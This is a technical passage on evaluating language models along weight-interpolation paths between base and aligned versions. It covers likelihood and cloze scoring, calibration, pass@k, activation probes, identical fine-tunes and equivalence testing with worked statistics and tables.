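Some improvements from later training are clearly harder to get than a change of format. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write step-by-step instructions for practical tasks, with a language model as judge. It applied the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points to every copy. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a copy taken 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the finished base model.

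One argument is that if reinforcement learning had only changed the format of the answers, it should have helped checkpoints from early in pretraining almost as much as the finished base model. This is good evidence that the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning created a new ability, because the training may have drawn out one that the finished base model already had.

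### What to log at every λ

Researchers should save every prompt and reply in full. As Lyu's study shows, they can then grade the same text with a new extractor without running the models again. For each benchmark and each position on the path, they should also record:

| Quantity | What it helps detect |
|---|---|
| Share of questions refused, by subject | Refusals concentrated in fields such as biology, law or security |
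| Share of attempts with an extractable answer, under a strict and a lenient extractor | Changes in answer format |
| Score, accuracy among extracted answers, and both bounds | How much the missing answers could matter |
| Accuracy on questions that every model on the path answered readably | Selection of easy questions |
| Share of replies that ended with a stop token, and share that hit the length limit | Run-on or truncated answers |
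| Median reply length | Longer reasoning learned in tuning |
| Total probability on the answer letters, and how often the top letter matches the written answer | First-token mismatch in likelihood scoring |
| Hand-checked sample of refusals, missing answers and extracted answers | Errors by the refusal classifier or the grader |

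## Measures of latent capability

Format, refusal and reply length can all change a benchmark score, so researchers need measurements that depend on them less. Several exist, but none measures latent capability directly, because each removes only some of the factors that can keep an ability from showing in the score.

### Likelihood of the correct answer

Likelihood scoring needs no generated text and can measure log loss as well as accuracy. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one. Log loss can detect changes that accuracy misses, such as a fall in p from 90% to 55%.

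Scores depend heavily on how the prompt presents the answer options. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Cloze scoring leaves them out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answer texts. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models both ways in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on multiple-choice MMLU. With cloze scoring, the gap was under a point and not statistically significant. Developers had begun adding question-and-answer data to pretraining around that time, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more.

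Cloze scoring relies on the assumption that a model capable of answering a question assigns a high probability to the wording of the correct answer. Long answers have lower probabilities, so researchers usually divide the log-probability by length. Even with this correction, alignment training can change which wordings the model assigns high probability. The method also doesn't measure reasoning that takes several written steps. It takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the model per answer option.

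Log loss has a further problem, which is overconfidence. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each, and both are right 80% of the time. One always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, the other 99%. The second model's log loss is:

−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 = 0.93

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of chosen answer | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
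| Overconfident | 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| Overconfident, after fitting a temperature | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

Although the overconfident model has the same latent capability as the well-calibrated one, its loss is higher than the 0.69 of a model that always gives each option 50%.

Fitting a temperature T corrects this. The researcher replaces each option's probability p_i with:

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

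and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of questions. Here T = 3.3 turns 99% and 1% into 80% and 20%, and accuracy stays the same. On a weight path, T needs fitting separately at every λ, because confidence usually rises towards the aligned end.

In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six instruct models had higher accuracy than their base versions but worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemma-3-4B's score rose from 0.197 for the base model to 0.416 for the instruct model with the chat template. With the same accuracy, the instruct model would have scored 0.419 if it had assigned probability 1 to every answer it chose.

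Training can also change which answers a model is most confident about, and a single temperature can't correct that. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence scores ranked models' outputs by quality before and after supervised fine-tuning. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in the other 104. Anyone who measures log loss after fine-tuning therefore has to refit the temperature, and should report accuracy alongside the loss.

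### Bits per byte on held-out text

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts ordinary text that it did not see in training. It converts the loss per token, L, into bits and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = L × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token, at 4.5 bytes per token, equals 0.64 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. When all models along a path share a tokenizer, bits per byte ranks them exactly as the loss does, so it adds only comparability with other model families to the loss check for barriers.

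Using bits per byte to measure capability assumes that better prediction reflects greater ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a base model's perplexity on its pretraining data predicts its average benchmark performance. But alignment training is designed to move a model away from predicting web text, so bits per byte can rise even if the model loses no knowledge. The measure takes very little compute and is useful as a warning of general damage, but a rise is weak evidence that a model can do less.

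### Worked examples in the prompt

Putting the same worked examples before each question shows every model the expected format. This method assumes that a model can pick up the format from a few examples, and that aligned and base models use the examples equally well. Eight examples nearly closed Llama-3-70B's gap on GSM8K (see the previous section).

Including a few examples in the prompt doesn't always reveal a model's latent capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used five examples in their MMLU and GSM8K prompts, and newer models still scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. A sensible check is to keep adding examples until the scores at both ends of the path stop rising, which requires only longer prompts.

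### Success in any of k attempts

A model may be able to solve a problem without doing so every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researcher generates n attempts at each question, with n at least k, counts the correct ones, c, and averages this over the questions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. With 20 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. Treating the observed success rate of 10% as exact would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. That method underestimates pass@5 on average.

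Pass@k measures ability only if correct answers come from ability rather than luck. It is therefore unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where someone guessing among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. Grading errors also accumulate. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model with no ability passes 18% of questions in 20 attempts. The measure works best for mathematics with exact answers and for code with thorough tests. Making n attempts takes n times as much compute as making one.

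Alignment training biases pass@k by making a model's attempts more alike. Suppose an aligned model gives the same answer every time and is right on 60% of questions, so its pass@1 and pass@20 are both 60%. A base model with a 20% chance of solving each question on any attempt has a pass@20 of 98.8%. The aligned model scores higher on pass@1 but lower on pass@20, so a researcher should report pass@k for several values of k and choose the sampling temperature by the same rule at every λ.

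### Losing variety without losing the information

Jang and colleagues (July 2026) measured a loss of this kind along two weight paths, keeping the prompt fixed. In their task, a model draws answers at random in stated proportions. The table shows the mean total-variation distance from those proportions and the average probability of each model's most probable answer.

| λ | Qwen2.5 error | Qwen2.5 favourite | OLMo-2 error | OLMo-2 favourite |
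|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.198 | 59% | 0.236 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 61% | 0.234 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.291 | 64% | 0.254 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.379 | 70% | 0.274 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.459 | 85% | 0.317 | 48% |
| 1.25 | 0.519 | 95% | 0.410 | 55% |

The Qwen2.5 path ends at the instruct model and the OLMo-2 path at the SFT model. Along both paths, the error grows as the favourite answer becomes more dominant. In the earlier comparison of OLMo-2 checkpoints, this trend continued through the later training stages, DPO and RLVR.

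The Qwen2.5-Coder control, which had further training but no instruction training, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 in the same experiment. This is good evidence that instruction training, rather than extra training in general, makes sampling worse.

The models may still understand the proportions they fail to reproduce. To test this, Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 draws in one reply, which lets a model describe the whole distribution at once. These are the mean errors for Llama-3.1-8B over five target distributions:

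| Request | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per reply | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 20 draws in one list | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Alignment appears to have removed an ability if only the first request is used, but the second request alone shows a slight gain.

However, Jang and colleagues report the description test on stated distributions for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, but not for any λ on the two swept paths, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. They did find that Qwen2.5's instruct version described opinion survey results more accurately (error 0.241) than it reproduced them by simulating respondents one at a time (error 0.525), but that is a different task, and they did not run it on the base model. A mixture at λ = 0.5 can probably still describe a distribution, but nobody has shown this.

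Describing a distribution is also much easier than sampling from it, because the prompt already states the proportions and the model only has to express them in another form. The result shows that the instruct model still understands the request, but it doesn't show that the model retains an intact latent ability to sample.

Raising the sampling temperature could restore some of the lost variety, but the temperature might have to be extreme. When the target was a 70:30 split, GPT-4o preferred one answer so strongly that Jang and colleagues estimated it would need a temperature near 17, while the public interface allows at most 2. With open weights, a researcher can apply a high temperature to the answer options alone rather than to every token, which would produce nonsense.

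### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that tries to read information directly from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations h at one layer, and fits:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A probe's accuracy on new statements estimates how much the model represents about them, even if the model would refuse to answer or use the wrong format. Probing requires one pass through the model per statement, a few thousand labels and very little training.

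The main assumption behind using a probe to measure latent capability is that the model can use any information the probe can decode. The model may not be able to, and a flexible probe may learn the task from its own training data. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline for memorisation, and testing it on subjects absent from its training data shows whether what it learned generalises.

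Alignment training can also move information to a different direction or layer, so a probe trained at λ = 0 may fail at λ = 1 even though the information is still there. Training a new probe at every λ avoids this, but probe accuracy could still rise without any new knowledge if alignment makes existing knowledge easier to read. Probe accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long calculation, so probes are better suited to measuring factual knowledge than general capability.

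### The same short fine-tune for every model

The most direct way to remove differences in format is to train every model on the path in the same format before testing it. The researcher fine-tunes a temporary copy of each model on identical examples, scores the copy and discards it. The harmful fine-tuning experiment starts from each model's original weights, because the format training might have changed its alignment.

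A simple model explains why this works. Let a model's score be a + γt, where a is its ability, t is how familiar it is with the task format, and γ is how much familiarity helps. Two models then differ by:

(a₁ − a₂) + γ(t₁ − t₂)

Suppose a base model and an aligned model both have an ability of 50 points, but familiarity adds 2 points to the base model's score and 12 to the aligned model's. The aligned model leads by 10 points. If further training raises the contribution of familiarity to 15 points for both, the lead disappears. This only works if the contribution of familiarity levels off, because otherwise the aligned model could stay ahead.

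Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the idea to their 56 base models, which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the multiple-choice tests, they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For mathematics, they used about 600,000 worked problems. They estimated the newer models' lead at equal pretraining compute before and after this training:

| Benchmark | Lead before (points) | Gap after (points) |
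|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Older models gained much more from the training than newer ones, as we would expect if they had been less familiar with the tasks. After the training, pretraining compute predicted MMLU scores even better than before, so the scores could still be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

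The incomplete results for MMLU-Pro and MATH suggest that the training has to match the test's format closely. The multiple-choice training questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The mathematics training problems also contained much less LaTeX than MATH does.

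Another of their experiments is closer to comparing models along a weight path. They gave one copy of each older model some task training and left the other copy unchanged. The trained copies then led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both copies received further task training, the gap was 0.6 points on each benchmark. Giving models the same task training can therefore remove an advantage that came from earlier task training, at least when both rounds use the same data.

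The method also mostly worked for 36 instruct and chat models. The newer models' lead fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe performance as equalised, which is fair relative to the original GSM8K gap, but the remaining 2.7 points would exceed an equivalence margin of two points.

None of these experiments compares models along a weight path. Fine-tuning takes the most compute of the measures. Training all 56 models took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with about 400 for the evaluations. Testing a path takes far less, because five positions with three training seeds each require 15 short runs per format.

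At the standard learning rate, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 and four other models, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for those five. A rate that suits the base model could likewise damage the aligned one and make its capability falsely appear lower. It is safer to try the same few learning rates at every λ and choose among them using separate questions.

### Does the training reveal an ability or teach it?

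Training on 600,000 worked mathematics problems may itself teach the models mathematics. If so, their equal scores after training measure what they can learn rather than what they could already do.

Learning during the fine-tune matters less if every model learns the same amount. A fine-tune that added three points at every position would leave the differences along the path unchanged. But weaker models may learn more. If alignment training had really lowered the model's ability by four points and the fine-tune restored them, capability would look constant along the path when it was not.

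The objection is much weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the multiple-choice training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which come with a passage to answer from. These questions can teach a model to choose a letter, but they contain little of the law or virology that MMLU tests. The GSM8K training problems closely resemble the test problems, so some of the improvement is probably new skill.

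Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, which teaches the format. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each reply that agrees with the majority of the model's own replies. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model before this training, but the gap almost disappeared afterwards.

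The 27 points probably overstate the original difference, because Wang and Heckel took those scores from other papers, whose prompts and graders may have differed. Their method also may not only reveal existing ability. It applies hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is how many of the fine-tuned models got their lead, so the base model may have caught up by receiving similar training.

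Two results are evidence against the idea that the method simply makes all models equal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead. Models trained on half of the MATH-500 questions also had very close scores on the two halves, so they had not merely fitted the questions they were trained on.

The method is also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning on data from other sources. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on which of four datasets Wang and Heckel used for supervised fine-tuning, but by less than 1% depending on which single example their method used. On GSM8K, their method took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. But the method can fail badly, as when a model trained without the labelled example learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time on a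 test of medical diagnosis. This happened because the method rewards unanimous replies whether or not they are right.

Three checks help to separate revealing from teaching:

The researcher can fine-tune on small datasets of, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples and plot the score against the number of examples. A quick rise followed by a plateau suggests that the model was learning the format, while a steady rise suggests that it was learning the subject. However, too little training may leave the models unequally familiar with the task. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models were still improving on MMLU between 16,000 and 64,000 examples. Models that have already had instruction training probably need fewer examples, but a base model at λ = 0 may not.

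The training examples can use the test's format but contain nothing that teaches the ability being tested. For a multiple-choice test, each question can contain its own answer, such as a sentence about a red box followed by a question about the box's colour. For mathematics, sums like 3 + 4 can teach the model to box its answer and stop. If this training closes a gap between two positions, format almost certainly caused the gap. If the gap remains, the cause may be ability, or a skill that simple sums don't exercise, such as writing out intermediate steps.

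A **weak control model**, which is known to lack the ability, can be given the same training to show how much the training itself adds. The smallest models in the MMLU experiment stayed near chance even after 64,000 examples, so the examples alone did not supply the knowledge, but models that small may also be too weak to learn it. A better control for a weight path is a copy of the base model that has been deliberately damaged by moving its weights in a random direction until accuracy falls by about four points. If the damaged copy still scores lower after the fine-tune, the method can detect a real loss of that size. Otherwise, a flat result along the alignment path is not convincing evidence that capability stayed constant.

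### A small battery and how to read it

Three measures cover most needs, because they have different weaknesses:

- **Cloze scoring**, with accuracy and temperature-corrected log loss. Refusals and answer extraction can't affect it, but wording can, and it doesn't test written reasoning.
- **A written test with worked examples.** It does test reasoning, but refusals, reply length and grading can still distort it.
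- **A written test after a short, identical fine-tune on unrelated content.** It removes most differences in format and willingness to answer, but it may restore abilities that a model had lost.

Bits per byte is cheap enough to add as an alarm. Pass@k is worth its cost for mathematics and code when single-attempt scores change.

Some disagreement is normal, because a model can know something in one format and not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's pretraining. Once a fact had appeared in another format, the model could also pick it out in a multiple-choice question by the expected point in training in 72.3% of cases. For completing a sentence, the figure was only 31.9%. Averaging the measures would hide such differences, which are often informative:

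| Pattern along the path | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Written score changes; cloze accuracy and the fine-tuned score stay flat | Format or refusals | Check extraction and refusal rates |
| Raw log loss rises; accuracy and corrected log loss stay flat | Overconfidence | Report calibration separately |
| Cloze accuracy falls; both written scores stay flat | A change in preferred wording | Rephrase the answers and test again |
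| Cloze accuracy and the written score fall; the fine-tuned score stays flat | A suppressed ability, or one that the fine-tune retaught | Use less data and the damaged control |
| Cloze accuracy stays flat; both written scores rise | Better multi-step reasoning, or longer replies | Compare reply lengths and pass@k |
| Pass@1 stays flat; pass@20 falls | Less varied attempts | Raise the sampling temperature |
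| All three measures move in the same direction | A real change in capability | Treat capability as not constant |

The fourth pattern is the hardest to interpret, and its interpretation depends on what the models are for. In the susceptibility experiment, harmful fine-tuning will also retrain every model, so an ability that returns after a few hundred unrelated examples is unlikely to explain a large difference in the outcome. But if people will use a model as it is, they won't have that ability until someone restores it. Researchers should therefore choose which measure they will use to judge whether capability stayed constant before testing the models along the path. Otherwise, they could pick whichever measure changed least.

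## Testing whether capability was constant

Scores along a path are never exactly equal, so a researcher has to decide whether the differences are small enough to call capability constant. A benchmark with too few questions can fail to show a significant difference even when capability has changed, yet researchers often treat two scores as the same if they don't differ significantly.

On the Gemma-3-12B path discussed earlier, the base model scores 34.65% on GPQA and the instruct model scores 33.64%. This drop is far from significant, but GPQA has only 546 distinct questions, and the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.7. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial loss. A smaller benchmark would have made a significant result even less likely.

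### The equivalence test

The two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure assumes the opposite, that capability changed by at least the margin δ, and checks whether the data contradict this assumption. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) says this "shifts the burden of proof". Let d be the true difference between two models, d̂ the observed difference, and SE the standard error of d̂, which is the typical size of its sampling error.

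1. Fix δ and the reference model before seeing any scores.
2. Test whether capability fell by δ or more. Compute (d̂ + δ)/SE and reject this possibility if the result is above 1.645, the 5% threshold.
3. Test whether capability rose by δ or more, using (δ − d̂)/SE and the same threshold.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests reject. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

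Both one-sided tests pass exactly when the 90% interval, d̂ ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses a 5% level. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two limits.

### The test on published scores

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies, the standard error of the difference, treating the scores as independent, is:

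SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n} ≈ √(0.49 / 12,032) ≈ 0.64 points

From λ = 0 to 0.4, Gemma-3-12B gains 1.90 points. With a two-point margin, the test against a large fall gives (1.90 + 2)/0.64 = 6.1, which passes. The test against a large rise gives (2 − 1.90)/0.64 = 0.16, which fails. From λ = 0.4 to 0.6, the model loses 0.49 points, and the same two tests give 2.4 and 3.9. Both pass, so the models at 0.4 and 0.6 are equivalent within that margin.

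The table compares each position with the base model, using the spherical-interpolation scores from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. "Constant" means the interval lies inside the margin, and "undecided" means it crosses one of the margin's limits. An interval entirely outside the margin would show a change.

| λ | Change from base | 90% interval | Verdict at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
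| 0.1 | +0.84 | −0.21 to 1.89 | Constant |
| 0.2 | +1.59 | 0.54 to 2.64 | Undecided |
| 0.3 | +1.76 | 0.71 to 2.81 | Undecided |
| 0.4 | +1.90 | 0.85 to 2.95 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | +1.72 | 0.67 to 2.77 | Undecided |
| 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.36 to 2.46 | Undecided |
| 0.7 | +0.87 | −0.18 to 1.92 | Constant |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.27 to 0.83 | Constant |
| 0.9 | −0.92 | −1.97 to 0.13 | Constant |
| 1 | −2.53 | −3.57 to −1.49 | Undecided |

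Only four of the nine mixtures pass, although all nine raw scores are within two points of the base model's. The instruct model is significantly worse than the base model, but the data don't show that it is worse by more than two points. On BBH, the instruct model gains 9.0 points, with an interval of about 7.5 to 10.5, so the difference there is clearly larger than two points.

The pass between λ = 0.4 and 0.6 is less useful than it looks. Picking that range after seeing that the curve is flat there means choosing the data to fit the conclusion. The MATH score also rises by eight points over the same range, while the ToxiGen score, the study's proposed measure of alignment, rises by less than three points.

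The published GPQA scores for this path also almost certainly pool all three versions of the benchmark, which counts the 198 questions in the smallest version three times. The versions are nested and have 198, 448 and 546 questions, which add up to 1,192. All eleven published scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,192. For example, 413/1,192 is 34.65%.

If the 1,192 answers were independent, an observed difference of zero could establish equivalence to within 3.2 points. But the answers cover only 546 distinct questions, which raises the smallest possible margin to about 4.7 points. The margin is slightly larger still because some questions are counted two or three times and others once. If a model always answers a repeated question the same way, the pooled score is only as precise as a score on 1,192²/(198 × 3² + 250 × 2² + 98 × 1²) ≈ 493 equally weighted questions,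 and the smallest margin is 5.0 points. No set of GPQA scores could therefore pass a test with a two-point margin unless the test paired answers by question.

### Choosing the margin

The best basis for δ is how much capability affects the outcome under study. Suppose a pilot experiment suggests that each extra point of capability changes misalignment after harmful fine-tuning by half a point. If the researcher wants differences in capability to explain no more than one point of misalignment, δ should be two points. The pilot's estimate will be uncertain, so it is safer to use the upper end of its interval, which gives a smaller δ.

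*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose its margin in a similar way. The gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, so it set a margin of 5 points for differences within the top group, and also reported results at 3 and 7. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, the same size as the smallest effect it was meant to rule out. The paper acknowledges that passing this test does not rule out an effect of that size.

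Researchers can also base the margin on how much results vary between training seeds or between other measurements that should agree. For example, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a measured tolerance. The argument is that a difference no larger than the one between two runs of the same training is hardly worth controlling. But when training is noisy, this method allows a wide margin, even if a difference of that size affects the outcome. Seed variation is better used to check whether a margin is realistic.

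A known difference can show when an equivalence margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03 or 0.05. The study also included a design that was better by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), which would have counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.05.

A margin chosen for one kind of score often doesn't suit another. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* partly justified a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale by noting that this was about 0.2 standard deviations. Right-or-wrong answers have a standard deviation of about 50 points when accuracy is near 44%, so the same rule would allow a 10-point change on MMLU-Pro.

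If nobody fixed a margin in advance, a researcher can still report the smallest margin at which the data would pass the test. For λ = 0.4 above, this is 2.95 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible.

### Pairing the questions

The standard error of 0.64 ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If they find the same questions hard, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance of a paired difference, which gives:

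SE_paired = √[(q − d̂²) / n]

Here q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. With 12,032 questions, the standard error is about 0.29 percentage points if q is 10% and 0.41 if q is 20%.

Pairing could change some of the verdicts in the table. The model at λ = 0.6 would pass if there were fewer than about 15% of questions on which one model was right and the other, it or the base model, was wrong. The model at λ = 0.4 would fail whatever that percentage was. Its accuracy is 1.9 points higher than the base model's, so the two must differ on at least 1.9% of questions, and even at that minimum the interval would reach 2.1 points.

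The number of questions needed also depends on q:

n = q × (2.93 / δ)²

Here δ is a proportion, so two points is 0.02. This gives an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. The constant is the sum of 1.645, for the 5% level, and 1.28. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, but the estimate can miss the margin on either side, so the 20% chance of failure has to be split between the two. His sample sizes therefore give a 60% chance of passing rather than the stated 80%. The last column of this table corrects for that, using the median disagreement he found between compressed models and their originals:

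| Benchmark | Distinct questions | Median disagreement | Questions needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 5.3% | 1,150 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 4.4% | 940 |
| GPQA | 546 | 4.8% | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.7% | 1,640 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1,324 | 14.1% | 3,020 |

Only MMLU-Pro and BBH are large enough. Models far apart on a weight path probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so the number of questions needed may be higher. It also grows quickly if the true difference isn't zero, because that difference uses up part of the margin. For example, a true difference of one point leaves only one point of a two-point margin.

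When a model's answers are sampled randomly, its score on each question is noisy. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In his example, sampling four answers instead of one halves the variance of the model's overall score. The formula for SE_paired then no longer applies, and the researcher should replace q − d̂² with the variance of the per-question differences.

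### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

The disagreement rate is worth reporting for its own sake. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The numbers of flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the models' confidence. When Llama-2-70B's chat version answered an MMLU question correctly, its top two options differed in probability by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more often. Under one form of 4-bit compression, 13.2% of its wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

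Singh found that in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of those, the two models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors can alter a model's output when the hardware or the batch of requests changes, even at temperature zero. Running the reference model twice shows how many flips to expect from rounding errors alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test of a model against itself.

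Whether flips matter depends on the claim. Balanced flips are harmless if only average ability is likely to affect the outcome. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that flips matter for knowledge, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. In the susceptibility experiment, the main danger is that flips cluster by subject. If the harmful data are bad medical advice, a model that has lost medical knowledge is not a fair comparison, even if an equal gain in mathematics keeps its average unchanged.

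Harmon and colleagues found large gains in mathematics after instruction tuning, and the most forgetting in culture and general knowledge. Testing every subject separately would leave too few questions in each, so the researcher should name in advance a few subjects that could affect the outcome and test only those separately.

### Many positions and benchmarks

Ten positions and four benchmarks make 40 tests. Claiming that capability is constant in all of them means every test has to pass. Each test can keep its 5% level without correction, because requiring all of them to pass already protects against a false claim.

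Requiring every test to pass makes a study more likely to miss real constancy. If capability were constant and each of 40 independent tests had an 80% chance of passing, all 40 would pass only about once in 7,500 attempts. The real chance is higher because the tests share a reference model and many questions. A study of a whole path still needs either more questions than the table above shows or fewer positions.

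A correction is necessary if the researcher plans to report whichever tests pass. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *NOLLI* (2026) used it to compare 12 models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. All 12 passed at a margin of 10 points. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, but the largest was 4.8 points, which is too small to matter at that margin.

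Correction doesn't solve the problem of choosing a flat stretch of the path after seeing the scores. A researcher who wants to search for one can use half the questions to find it and the other half to test it.

### Floors and ceilings

A simple model from Harmon and colleagues helps to show how little room a score near chance has to fall. It assumes that a language model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With k options and accuracy a, the share of questions it knows is:

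known = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

By this formula, the base version of Gemma-3-12B can answer about 13% of GPQA and 36% of MMLU-Pro without guessing. A two-point drop on MMLU-Pro would mean losing about 6% of those answers. The same drop on GPQA would mean losing a fifth, because the model would still get some of the lost answers right by guessing. For Gemma-3-4B, which scores 29.5% on GPQA, the loss would be over 40%. *NOLLI* avoids this problem by excluding models at the floor from its equivalence result.

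If the reference model scores 98%, a two-point margin allows another model's error rate to double from 2% to 4%. Researchers should choose benchmarks on which every model scores well away from both ends of the scale, or set the margin as a share of the reference model's accuracy or error rate.

### Questions that are not independent

All these standard errors are too small if the questions come in related groups. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For a paired comparison, the corrected formula is:

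SE = (1/n) × √{Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̂)]²}

Here d_ic is the difference between the two models' scores on question i in group c. The inner sum adds the deviations within a group before squaring, so errors in the same direction no longer cancel. The formula also works for the repeated GPQA questions if each distinct question counts as a group.

The tests above concern one particular pair of endpoints. A claim about a training method in general needs several training runs, and adding questions can't make up for having too few runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* based its equivalence test on three run averages. It had not linked its question-level results across conditions, so it could not pair the questions.

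### A reporting template

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with question-level results for the tasks in the claim. He proposes that every such claim report a margin, a paired test, the disagreement rate, the required sample size and the question-level results. A weight path needs a few more entries. This example is for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro:

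| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Models compared | λ = 0.6 against the base model |
| Scoring | Likelihood, with five worked examples |
| Margin, reason and date fixed | ±2 points, chosen after the scores were public |
| Questions and groups | 12,032 questions, no grouping assumed |
| Scores | 42.35% (base) and 43.76% |
| Difference and 90% interval | +1.41 (0.36 to 2.46), unpaired |
| Right to wrong, and wrong to right | Not reported |
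| Flips when the same model runs twice | Not reported |
| Share known by the reference model | About 36% |
| Number of tests and any correction | 10 positions, no correction |
| Change in alignment over the same range | ToxiGen from 43.2 to 45.9 |
| Verdict | Undecided; constant if the models disagree on under 15% of questions |

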